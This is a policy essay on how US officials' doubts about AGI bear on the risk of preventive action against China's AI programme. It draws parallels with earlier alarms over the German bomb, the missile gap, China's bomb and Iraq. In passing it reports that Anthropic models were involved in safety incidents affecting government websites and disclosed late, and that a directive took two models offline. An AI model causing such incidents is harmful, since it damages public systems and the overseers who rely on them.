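Slow adoption would give a rival time to respond. An army with AGI would still have to buy equipment, test it and retrain its officers, and foreign spies would notice much of this. A background paper by Oliver Stephenson in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes the view that AI is a "normal technology", like steam power or electricity, which will improve over a long period and take even longer to spread through society. Someone who holds this view can accept that a laboratory has built a remarkable system and still expect the military balance to change little over the next year.

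Doubt about a lasting lead weakens the case for force the most. Suppose an official is certain that AGI will arrive within three years but sees only a 0.2 chance that it will be decisive. The official's credence in a near and decisive AGI is then 0.2, well below the 0.5 at which attacking became worthwhile in the earlier example's starting case. More evidence that AGI is near cannot raise this credence, because the official is already certain of that.

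Distrusting AI companies is different from doubting the technology. An official who ignores everything the companies say still needs to estimate how good Chinese AI will be in 2028, and may get a more alarming estimate from an intelligence agency.

### David Sacks and the missing take-off

David Sacks, a technology investor, was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science advisers. On 9 August 2025 he wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios reported in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). "Doomer" is slang for someone who expects AI to end in disaster.

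Sacks argued against the idea of a rapid take-off, or intelligence explosion, that would leave one model far ahead of the rest. He wrote that the leading models scored about the same on tests, that companies kept overtaking one another, and that each model was developing its own strengths, such as coding or mathematics, so none was becoming good at everything. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces a longer version of the post, in which he acknowledged strong progress. He also allowed that the situation could change.

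Fortune (2025) read the post mainly as reassurance about the economy, but it also bears directly on security. Sacks disputed the mechanism that is supposed to turn a small lead into an enormous one. If he was right, a country that came second would be slightly behind rather than helpless. A saboteur would also gain little by wrecking one American project, since Sacks counted five major American companies competing at the frontier.

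Sacks's post was good evidence that no take-off had happened by August 2025, but weaker evidence about the future. In the usual account, the feedback from AI improving AI becomes powerful only once AI does a large share of AI research. Companies could keep overtaking one another for years before that point and stop soon after it. METR's estimate that AI had sped up Anthropic's research considerably by October 2026 suggests that the conditions Sacks observed were already changing, although other companies were still competing with Anthropic.

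Despite his doubts, he worried about China. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he called the doomer mindset a "self-inflicted injury" in the AI race. He saw Americans' fear of the technology as itself a threat to their lead, so he could dismiss the most dramatic forecasts about AI and still press for speed.

In September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown, Trump's former AI czar said, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he told the two companies they were the frontier, so they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. He objected to their requests for a government approval process and an exemption from antitrust law, and thought product liability and market pressure already disciplined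 them.

Sacks probably would not have invited the two leading American companies to give up superintelligence if he had thought it was near and would decide the contest with China. He may have meant the offer as a taunt, but it suggests he was more worried about regulation than about coming second.

### Sriram Krishnan's race for market share

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI until mid-2026, went further than Sacks on timing, writing on X in 2025 that the idea of imminent AGI had effectively been proved wrong. He still thought the United States was in a race with China and had to win it.

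According to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), Krishnan described the race at an event on 17 September 2025 as a contest over the whole AI "stack" of chips, models and applications. He said the aim was for most of the world to use American products, and that "the metric is market share." He suggested measuring this by counting the tokens (word fragments) that each country's systems process, though outsiders would struggle to get the Chinese figures.

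This definition changes which policies make sense, because a country racing for customers might sell its rival some useful chips, while one racing to a decisive AGI should be reluctant to sell any. Krishnan argued that American chip sales to China slow the development of Chinese suppliers such as Huawei by taking revenue from them. Earlier the same afternoon, Dario Amodei had argued that such sales were self-defeating even if the goal was market share, because the chips help China improve its models. The Chinese government had just told its technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips, which Axios took as a sign that the government might agree with Krishnan.

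Krishnan's other work in government also suggests that he was not indifferent to AI. The Milken Institute's short biography, *Sriram Krishnan*, calls him a key architect of the AI Action Plan. Before his departure, he helped broker deals that gave the government early access to models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*. He did this even though he had dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent.

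Krishnan's doubts seem to have redirected his urgency towards market share rather than reduced it. This probably makes an attack less likely, because bombing a Chinese data centre would do little to sell American chips in Kenya, and a race for market share, like Brian Mast's "indefinite race", has no end point. But it does not make the rivalry friendlier, since both governments can keep fighting over customers, standards and supply chains.

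### JD Vance and the denial of Skynet

In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* that he had read *AI 2027*, which makes the case for short timelines. When Douthat asked about a pause, Vance worried that China would not take one. Like Dusty Johnson at the House hearing a month later, he responded to a warning about AI with a concern about China.

In September 2026, JD Vance mostly questioned the motives of the people warning about AI. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reports that he found it "a little bit weird" that AI companies were begging for regulation, and said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". He added that he didn't think Americans should be scared of anything.

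Two weeks later, after technology executives met at the White House, Vance said that many Americans imagined killer robots seizing the country's nuclear weapons, and that this was "just not gonna happen" (IANS, *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance*). He did think careless companies could build products that hurt people, and he named hacking as the most obvious harmful use of the best models so far.

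Vance denied that people would lose control of AI, but someone who holds that view can still believe that AGI is near or decisive. An official who expects AGI to obey its owner may find it more attractive as a weapon. Sunil recounts that in 2025 Vance compared AI to the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, dangerous in the wrong hands and a tool for liberty in the right ones. On that view, the United States has a strong reason to get AGI first. Officials who doubt that AI will go rogue therefore lack one of the main reasons for restraint but still have a reason to race.

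Vance does have some concerns about AI, however. Lotz (2026), in *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*, describes Vance's unease at a burial ceremony for a retired AI model and notes that Vance told Air Force Academy graduates in May that people, not machines, must make life-and-death decisions. Both remarks are about how people use AI, and neither contains a forecast.

Much official scepticism concerns issues other than when AGI will arrive. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He was giving an opinion about who should govern the technology, so his remark is not evidence of when he expects AGI.

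### Distrust without agreement

Distrust of AI companies is common in both parties, but it leads them to different policies. In October 2026 Curi quoted a letter from Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, which complained about Amodei's "panic-inducing commentary". Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat who had asked about compulsory checks on AI the year before, said, "You cannot trust billionaires to make decisions to keep us safe." Moreno's distrust is a reason to discount AI companies' warnings, while Khanna's is a reason to regulate the people who issue them.

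Some of the distrust comes from how Anthropic disclosed safety incidents rather than from money. Amodei did not mention at the White House meeting in late September that Anthropic's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites, and the company told officials about them on 8 October. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the government once its reviews were complete. An official who feels misled about these incidents may well discount the company's forecasts about AGI.

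### Officials who took AGI seriously

Under President Biden, some senior officials took very advanced AI more seriously. Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser, said in an interview published in March 2025 that he expected AGI during Trump's term. The headline, "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming", overstated the case. Buchanan was only one former adviser, he said he did not love the term "AGI", and the people running the government by then doubted him.

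Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, was less specific about dates. In an October 2024 speech on Biden's AI memorandum, he said that officials had to prepare for the whole range of paths AI might take. In January 2025, he warned in a farewell interview with Axios that the next few years could determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America prevailed in the AI arms race. He sounded much more alarmed than Sacks did that August.

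Yet the two administrations' policies differed less than these statements suggest. Both restricted some chip sales, sought to examine new models and talked to Beijing, and neither publicly advocated bombing Chinese data centres. The lack of a strike therefore can't be credited to the sceptics' doubts, because officials who took the claims seriously did not call for one either.

### What changed during 2026

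Officials' views shifted most clearly on what existing models can do. After leaving his post, Sacks still said in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* that AI had become "the new climate change", a supposed catastrophe with very little evidence behind it. But he also described Anthropic's Mythos model as "at the level of a cyber weapon". In September, Vance similarly dismissed the doomsday story but expressed real concern about hacking.

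Neither of them appears to have changed his mind about AGI itself. A model can be a formidable hacking tool without being able to do most human work or giving its owner a lasting lead. Officials can also observe hacking directly, but have to take AGI forecasts partly on trust.

In early October, days after telling agencies to say "super intelligence", Trump created the Super Intelligence Force. Its purpose is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). According to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. His co-leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal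 personnel office.

Putting an intelligence chief in charge of the new task force suggests that the White House regards AI as a security matter. But a government that expected a decisive contest within two years would probably not give a consumer protection regulator and a personnel manager such prominent places on it. Trump has also kept opposing a slowdown, arguing that it would help China, so the task force is weak evidence that he now believes AGI is imminent.

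### Preparing without believing

Officials can reasonably prepare for AGI while doubting that it is coming. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) argues that national security leaders rarely choose their crises. The September 11 attacks overturned George W. Bush's plan to reduce America's commitments abroad, the Arab revolutions pulled Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope of a stable relationship with Moscow. Policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the worst forms those forces could take.

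Chorev and Predd want leaders to be ready to adapt whether they are "bullish or bearish" about AI, because events could force decisions on them this decade or even this presidential term. Their examples are all surprises that did happen, which makes preparation look more reliably worthwhile than it is, since governments also spend money on dangers that never arrive. Still, if the preparations are cheap, the argument holds even for leaders who think such events have only a modest probability.

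Suppose a plan costs 1 and would cut a loss of 100 by a fifth if the danger proved real. It would then save 20, so it is worth funding if the probability of the danger is above 5%. With these invented numbers, an official who puts the probability at 10% could consistently fund the plan and refuse to consider a war.

Some 80 people discussed such measures at the US Capitol on 18 September 2025, the day after Krishnan explained his race for market share. The Federation of American Scientists held the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, which funded it, and published a report in January 2026. Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, two Democrats with technical backgrounds, attended. Participants spoke on condition that nobody would attribute their remarks to them, so Lieu's attendance shows his interest in AGI but not his opinion of the claims.

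Participants disagreed widely about timing. Some had seen forecasts fail too often to base policy on any of them, while others noted that experts' forecasts had kept getting shorter. They broadly agreed that this uncertainty strengthened the case for early "no-regrets" planning, meaning steps that would be useful whatever happened. The options that the Federation drew from the discussion included:

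- government staff who can test advanced models for themselves
- exercises on AI misuse, loss of control and escalation
- secure channels through which companies can report incidents
- a coordination centre, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center
- closer planning with allies

The officials were sceptical of a Manhattan Project for AI, because private companies in many countries do most of the work and a secret state programme could not control it. They also questioned whether governments were driving the AI race, and thought competition between companies explained more of it.

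The AI Now Institute argues that the supposed race to build AGI gives governments an excuse to "sit on their hands" while existing AI affects people's lives. This objection has force against exercises about a distant superintelligence, but much less against employing staff who can test a model, since they would be just as useful for catching faults in the systems that agencies already use.

If a forecast of AGI is wrong, a government that prepared for it loses less than one that took preventive action against a rival. Preparation mostly changes a country's own ability to respond, and a testing centre will still have tested many models even if AGI never comes. A government that sabotaged a Chinese laboratory would have attacked a nuclear power because of a mistaken forecast, and could not undo the attack.

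Some measures, such as export controls, fall between the two. A plan to strike data centres is formally a preparation, but if it leaked, Beijing would be unlikely to see it as one, and the officers who wrote it could readily propose it in a crisis. A useful test is whether a measure would still look sensible in 2040 if nobody had built AGI by then. Incident reporting would easily pass, but a list of Chinese targets probably would not.

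### Which doubts have weakened

By December 2026, doubts about capability had weakened the most. The gains in mathematics, hacking and AI research described earlier make it very hard to maintain, as Krishnan did in 2025, that events have disproved imminent AGI. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. They also write that unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs impractical amounts of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group.

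Doubts about the speed of adoption have held up much better. Models that prove theorems still do ordinary office tasks less well than an employee would, and armed forces usually change more slowly than offices. Panellists at the Capitol meeting suggested that the advantage might go to the country that most effectively integrates good-enough AI at scale, rather than the one with the best model.

Nobody has settled whether one developer's lead would last, either. Faster research makes an intelligence explosion more plausible, which counts against Sacks's 2025 argument. But it can also help the country in second place, if that country can copy methods or steal models. The evidence would have to show that one developer is pulling steadily away from the rest, and that its government could turn the gap into power over other states.

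Better models don't by themselves make company heads trustworthy. Government testing can ease officials' doubts, because an official who has watched a model break into a system no longer has to rely on its maker's description. The early-access deals that Krishnan helped arrange may therefore do more to ease those doubts than essays by Amodei.

### From disbelief to sudden alarm

Prolonged doubt about AGI could lead officials to respond hastily. One shocking demonstration might convince an official who has ignored AGI for years that the warnings were true. With no measured response prepared, the quickest options would then look best.

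An official's view could change abruptly. Suppose an official has a credence of 0.05 that AGI is near and decisive, then sees an event 20 times as likely if that is true as if it is false. The official's credence should rise to about 0.51, just above the threshold for attack in the starting case of the earlier example. If the same evidence arrived in small pieces over two years, a careful official would reach the same figure but have time to plan and talk to the other side.

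Vance's preferred approach makes a late jump more likely. He told reporters in September that the government should try what had worked in the past, such as competition and product liability, and "if it doesn't work in the future, then build it out from there". That is a sensible way to handle faulty products, since a government can learn from the early failures, but it works poorly if the first unmistakable failure is very large.

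There is little evidence that such a reversal will happen. Chorev and Predd's examples show that shocks can overturn a president's strategy, but those shocks were attacks, revolutions and an invasion, not technical demonstrations. Forecasters shortened their timelines sharply in November 2026 after a single report, but they revise their estimates routinely and do not command armed forces. The closest case involving a government is the June directive that forced Anthropic to take two models offline worldwide. It shows that the US government can act abruptly, but officials have not explained what alarmed them, and the directive targeted an American company.

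Most of the executive branch stayed calm in autumn 2026, which is some evidence that officials were not close to panic about China reaching AGI first. Eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown, VandeHei and Allen reported no new laws and no real enforcement. The companies had signed a voluntary agreement that Trump described as self-policing.

This calm could also be the disbelief that precedes alarm, and a few months is too short a time to tell. Officials could make a sudden swing to alarm less likely by deciding in advance what would change their minds. The Federation of American Scientists proposes watching for specific abilities, such as automating much of AI research, working independently for long periods or contributing meaningfully to strategic decisions. Sacks has said that he is open to evidence, but without specific criteria, the response to new evidence would depend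 heavily on the mood at the time.

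## Earlier alarms about rival weapons

American presidents have heard before that a rival was about to get a decisive weapon. The alarms concerned a German atomic bomb during the Second World War, Soviet missiles in the late 1950s, the Chinese bomb in the early 1960s, and Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction in 2002 and 2003. Only the alarm about Iraq ended with the United States starting a war.

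Alarms like these often involve threat inflation, presenting a danger as greater or nearer than the available evidence supports. But a warning that turns out to be false was not necessarily inflated, because the evidence available at the time may have supported it.

### The German atomic bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs. They added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. Szilard and several of the other physicists who pressed the case were refugees from Nazi Europe. They stood to gain research money, but they were driven much more by the fear that Hitler would get the bomb first.

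Their fear was reasonable. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission less than a year earlier, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. Even so, Roosevelt first responded by appointing a committee, which began by spending $6,000 on experiments. The government committed to building a bomb only after British scientists calculated in 1941 that a fairly small amount of uranium would be enough. The Manhattan Project then cost about $2 billion. Fear of Germany made the project urgent, but officials also needed a reason to think a bomb would work.

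The Allies attacked the German programme as well. In February 1943, Norwegian commandos blew up equipment at the Vemork plant, which made heavy water for German reactor research. American bombers hit the plant that November, and saboteurs later sank a ferry carrying the remaining heavy water, killing Norwegian civilians. The Allies were already fighting Germany, so these raids could not start a war. They are evidence that governments will sabotage a feared weapon when doing so adds little risk, but not that alarm about a weapon can lead countries at peace into war.

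Germany was not close to building a bomb. In 1942 its army had concluded that the research would not produce a weapon in time to affect the war, and German scientists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos found papers in Strasbourg that made this clear. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after learning that Germany had given up. Nearly everyone else stayed, and the United States used the bomb on Japan in August 1945.

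### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite that October. A committee advising President Eisenhower soon warned that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground by 1959. The Air Force, the newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop and Democratic senators, including John F. Kennedy, argued that the United States was falling behind. The Air Force stood to get more missiles and bombers, and the Democrats had an issue to campaign on in 1960.

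Intelligence agencies shared much of the alarm. A 1960 *National Intelligence Estimate* considered three possible Soviet missile programmes. Under the largest, Soviet planners could be highly confident by mid-1961 of severely damaging most American bomber bases in their first salvo. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) record how far the agencies' 1960 forecasts differed. The agencies cut their figures sharply in September 1961, in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*.

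| Estimate of Soviet ICBMs ready to launch | 1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, made in 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, made in 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, made in 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

Even the revised figure for 1961 was too high. Later histories usually put the deployed Soviet force at four missiles, plus any the Soviets could have fired from their test range.

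The Air Force gave the highest number each time, which suited its interests. But the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money and had reason to doubt its figures, still gave a forecast more than ten times too high, so self-interest explains only part of the error. The agencies also had little information and assumed that the Soviets would build missiles as fast as possible, and Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake by boasting. The 1961 estimate suggests that Moscow had probably decided to build only a few of its cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better model.

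Eisenhower doubted that there was a gap, partly because U-2 spy planes had not found the missiles, but he could not explain this publicly without revealing the flights. Satellite photographs later confirmed that he was right. By October 1961 Kennedy's deputy defence secretary was telling the public that American nuclear forces were far stronger than Soviet ones. Kennedy had already sped up missile production, however, and the build-up continued after the alarm had passed, much as the Manhattan Project had. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs.

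The United States had an obvious reason not to attack. The 1961 estimate found that the Soviet Union could still hit American cities, mostly with bombers and submarine-launched missiles. Serious planning for a first strike came when the gap was disappearing. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the White House aide Carl Kaysen outlined a surprise nuclear attack meant to destroy Soviet long-range forces on the ground. The new intelligence made this look more feasible because it showed there was less to destroy. Kennedy never ordered such an attack, but the episode supports Burdette and Demelash's view that a leading state may be more dangerous than one that fears it is behind.

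### The Chinese bomb

Kennedy did much to raise the alarm about China. Burr and Richelson (2000) reconstructed the debate from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test would probably be the worst event of the 1960s. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that the president considered a nuclear China "intolerable". Kennedy also wondered aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities.

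Kennedy had nothing obvious to gain personally from the alarm, but others did. Taiwan's government hoped to retake the mainland, and a Chinese bomb would end that hope. Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, came to Washington in September 1963 and proposed a commando raid. The Air Force wanted to spread American nuclear weapons among allies in the region. It forecast that China might test a bomb in late 1961, three years before China did so (Burr and Richelson, 2001, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*).

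In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to put pressure on China, including sabotage, a blockade, conventional air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon. They thought overt force was unrealistic unless the Soviet Union at least approved. That July, soon after the diplomat Averell Harriman arrived in Moscow to negotiate a test ban treaty, Kennedy told him to find out whether the Soviets would act against China themselves or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested, and said that China would become more restrained once it had the bomb. When Chiang proposed his raid, Kennedy asked whether the Chinese would shoot down the planes carrying 300 to 500 men. He did not want another operation based on hope, like the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961.

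Officials disagreed about how much a Chinese bomb would matter. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) reports that analysts at RAND and in the State Department's intelligence bureau expected China to remain cautious. A Pentagon office warned that by 1980 a serious conflict with China could kill 100 million Americans. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* recounts a September 1964 argument in which the Pentagon official Henry Rowen called the long-term implications "horrendous" and suggested a limited non-nuclear air attack. Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, replied, "With nuclear weapons comes caution."

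Rostow's colleague Robert Johnson had by then written the fullest analysis of a strike. Robert Johnson (1964), in *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action*, gave several reasons against one:

- It would delay China by perhaps four or five years at best. Washington would then have to decide whether to attack again, under worse conditions.
- American intelligence had probably not found all the important sites, and the attack would have to be fairly heavy to put even the known ones permanently out of use.
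- China might retaliate, for example against Taiwan.
- Without prior Chinese aggression, the United States would have trouble justifying an attack to its allies or anyone else.
- A Chinese bomb was not dangerous enough to justify such costs and risks.

The last reason did the most to weaken the case for force. In an earlier study, Robert Johnson had argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the real balance of power in Asia, because the United States could devastate China and China could not do the same. Burr and Richelson report that the White House aide Robert Komer saw less incentive to attack after reading it.

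On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided to let China test a bomb rather than launch an unprovoked attack alone. They approached Moscow once more, but the Soviet ambassador dismissed the idea. An election was weeks away, and Johnson was running as the candidate of peace. Officials had satellite photographs of a Chinese test site nearing completion, and were much surer than in 1961 that a test was coming. But they were less willing to use force to stop it because they had become less convinced that a Chinese bomb would be decisive.

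China tested its bomb on 16 October. The day before, the CIA had predicted a test within six to eight months. American analysts had also expected China to use plutonium, as the other nuclear powers had done in their first tests, and believed they had found a plutonium reactor at Baotou. The bomb instead used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that Robert Johnson's study had described as incomplete. A successful commando raid on Baotou alone would therefore not have stopped China's first bomb.

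Robert Johnson correctly predicted China's behaviour, although he was wrong about Lanzhou. Burr and Richelson conclude that officials who predicted caution were far more accurate than Kennedy and Bundy, and that an attack would have done much more harm than good. But Rowen, one of the alarmed officials, was right to worry that China would pass on nuclear technology. The Los Angeles Times describes how China later helped Pakistan build a bomb.

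Not everyone agreed with the decision against a strike. In his December 1964 paper *Destruction of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, George Rathjens of the US arms control agency argued that Robert Johnson had underrated how much destroying the facilities would discourage other countries from seeking the bomb. A presidential committee on nuclear proliferation considered an attack but did not recommend one, as Burr recounts in *The United States, China, and the Bomb*. The government relied instead on spy flights, satellites and trade controls meant to keep advanced products from China's nuclear programme. These controls are the closest Cold War parallel to today's restrictions on AI chips.

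### Iraq in 2003

The American case for invading Iraq rested on the claim that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding his nuclear programme. Vice President Dick Cheney said in August 2002 that there was "no doubt" Saddam had weapons of mass destruction. Iraqi exiles who hoped to replace Saddam supplied defectors who told alarming stories. One informant, code-named Curveball, told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories and later admitted that he had lied to help bring down the regime.

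Most of the officials seem to have believed that Iraq had some banned weapons. Saddam had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors had found a nuclear programme more advanced than outsiders had expected. But officials expressed much more certainty in public than the evidence supported. According to an October 2002 intelligence estimate, Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon and probably could not make one until 2007 to 2009 unless it obtained nuclear material abroad. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not find the evidence of a revived nuclear programme compelling. Energy Department experts thought that the aluminium tubes at the centre of the case were probably not for enriching uranium.

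Many of the officials had wanted Saddam gone for years. Donald Rumsfeld and Paul Wolfowitz, who ran the Pentagon, had signed a public letter in 1998 calling for his removal. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made the administration far less willing to tolerate hostile regimes. Wolfowitz said in 2003 that officials had settled on weapons of mass destruction as the main argument for war because it was the one everyone could agree on. The alarm about these weapons probably made it easier to win support for the war, and may have persuaded hesitant members of Congress, but it was not the only reason leaders wanted to fight.

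UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that the inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. The American-led team that searched the country afterwards concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no significant stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, although Saddam had hoped to resume work once sanctions ended.

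In his January 2003 State of the Union address, President Bush rejected waiting until the threat from Iraq was imminent. His case for war did not rely on a claim that an Iraqi attack was imminent. A government that already wants to act can argue that a distant deadline is a reason to act early, so doubts about AGI timelines would not necessarily restrain a president who wanted to attack.

### Why only Iraq led to a war

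| Target | Ability to hit back | Leaders' wish to act beforehand | Independent checks | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Strong, but already at war | Already fighting | Few until late 1944 | Manhattan Project, sabotage and bombing |
| Soviet Union | Nuclear bombers and submarines | Weak | Spy planes, then satellites | More American missiles |
| China | No bomb, but a large army and perhaps Soviet help | Strong under Kennedy, weak under Johnson | Photographs with large gaps, and a sceptical internal study | Trade controls and monitoring |
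| Iraq | Weak | Strong | UN inspectors and dissenting agencies | Invasion |

The target's ability to retaliate fits the outcomes well, as the theory of preventive war would predict. George W. Bush faced North Korea in the same months as Iraq. American officials said in October 2002 that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium programme, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its nuclear work was much further along than Iraq's, but Bush chose to negotiate with North Korea, which could shell Seoul and might already have had a bomb or two.

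Iraq was also where leaders most wanted to act, so the table can't be used to separate the two explanations. Kennedy's behaviour towards China helps a little. He wanted to stop China from getting the bomb, but he looked for Soviet help and did not order a raid, perhaps because of the likely consequences. However, he was assassinated before the question was settled, and Burr and Richelson think nobody can know what he would have done.

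Independent checks have done less to prevent rash decisions than advocates of testing and inspection might hope. Satellite images dispelled the belief in a missile gap, but the US government had no plan to attack anyway. Inspectors in Iraq did not stop leaders who had largely made up their minds to invade. In 1964, Robert Johnson's analysis of what China could do with a bomb seems to have mattered most, even though he and the CIA were wrong about how close China was to having one. Officials who want to avoid a rash decision about AGI may therefore need a sober study of its military effects at least as much as a better forecast of when it will arrive.

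These cases can't show how often alarms lead to preventive action. The total depends on whether the raids on Vemork count as preventive action, and historians remember these episodes because they were dramatic. Even if the cases were a random sample, one war in four would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 80%. The rate also depends on which cases are chosen. Israel's strikes on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and the American bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 would give four attacks out of four, while the Soviet Union in the 1940s, China, Pakistan and North Korea would give none.

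### How far AGI fits the pattern

American officials have to estimate a rival's progress in AI from incomplete information, as they did with the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes, and they may fill the gaps by assuming that the rival is taking the American approach. Analysts in the 1960s looked for plutonium because other nuclear powers had used it. Analysts today could make a similar mistake if they assume that Chinese laboratories need as much computing power as American ones.

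Unlike the earlier alarms, most claims about AGI come from companies that build and sell the technology. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that private companies do most AI development with little government involvement, unlike earlier technologies of comparable strategic importance such as nuclear weapons. The physicists who warned Roosevelt also helped build the bomb, but they worked for the government and did not own the result. The Air Force gained from claims of a missile gap, but the president could check its figures with spy planes and knew exactly how many missiles the United States had. With AGI, officials depend on companies for much of what they know about their own country's systems, and they have even less information about China's.

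The AI warnings also differ in whose progress they describe. In all four historical cases, the alarm was about what the rival was doing. AI executives mostly report that their own companies are close to AGI, and the fear of China comes from the added claim that it is not far behind. Part of the claim is therefore easier to test, since the government can ask to examine an American model, but the executives' reports give officials no direct evidence about Chinese models.

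A nuclear test is also unmistakable. Within days of the Chinese explosion, American aircraft had collected debris that revealed what kind of bomb it was. Stokes warned that AGI may arrive without any such clear event. Nor can analysts count AGI systems the way they count missile launchers in satellite photographs. Those photographs ended the alarm over the missile gap in about a year, but a false alarm about AGI could last much longer.

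China is a far more dangerous target now than in 1964, because it has nuclear missiles that can reach American cities. The United States would not bomb China before it had nuclear weapons, even to gain four or five years. It has much less reason to bomb a nuclear-armed China to gain six months, the delay Delaney uses to judge whether sabotage of an AI programme has worked. But to someone who expects an intelligence explosion, six months now might be worth more than five years were then.

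The 1964 deliberations are less reassuring about sabotage. Robert Johnson thought covert action was the most politically feasible option, and the government kept studying it after largely giving up on open attack. One of the main obstacles was the difficulty of flying about a hundred men deep into China to destroy a factory. A cyberattack on a data centre would avoid that obstacle because it could be carried out remotely.
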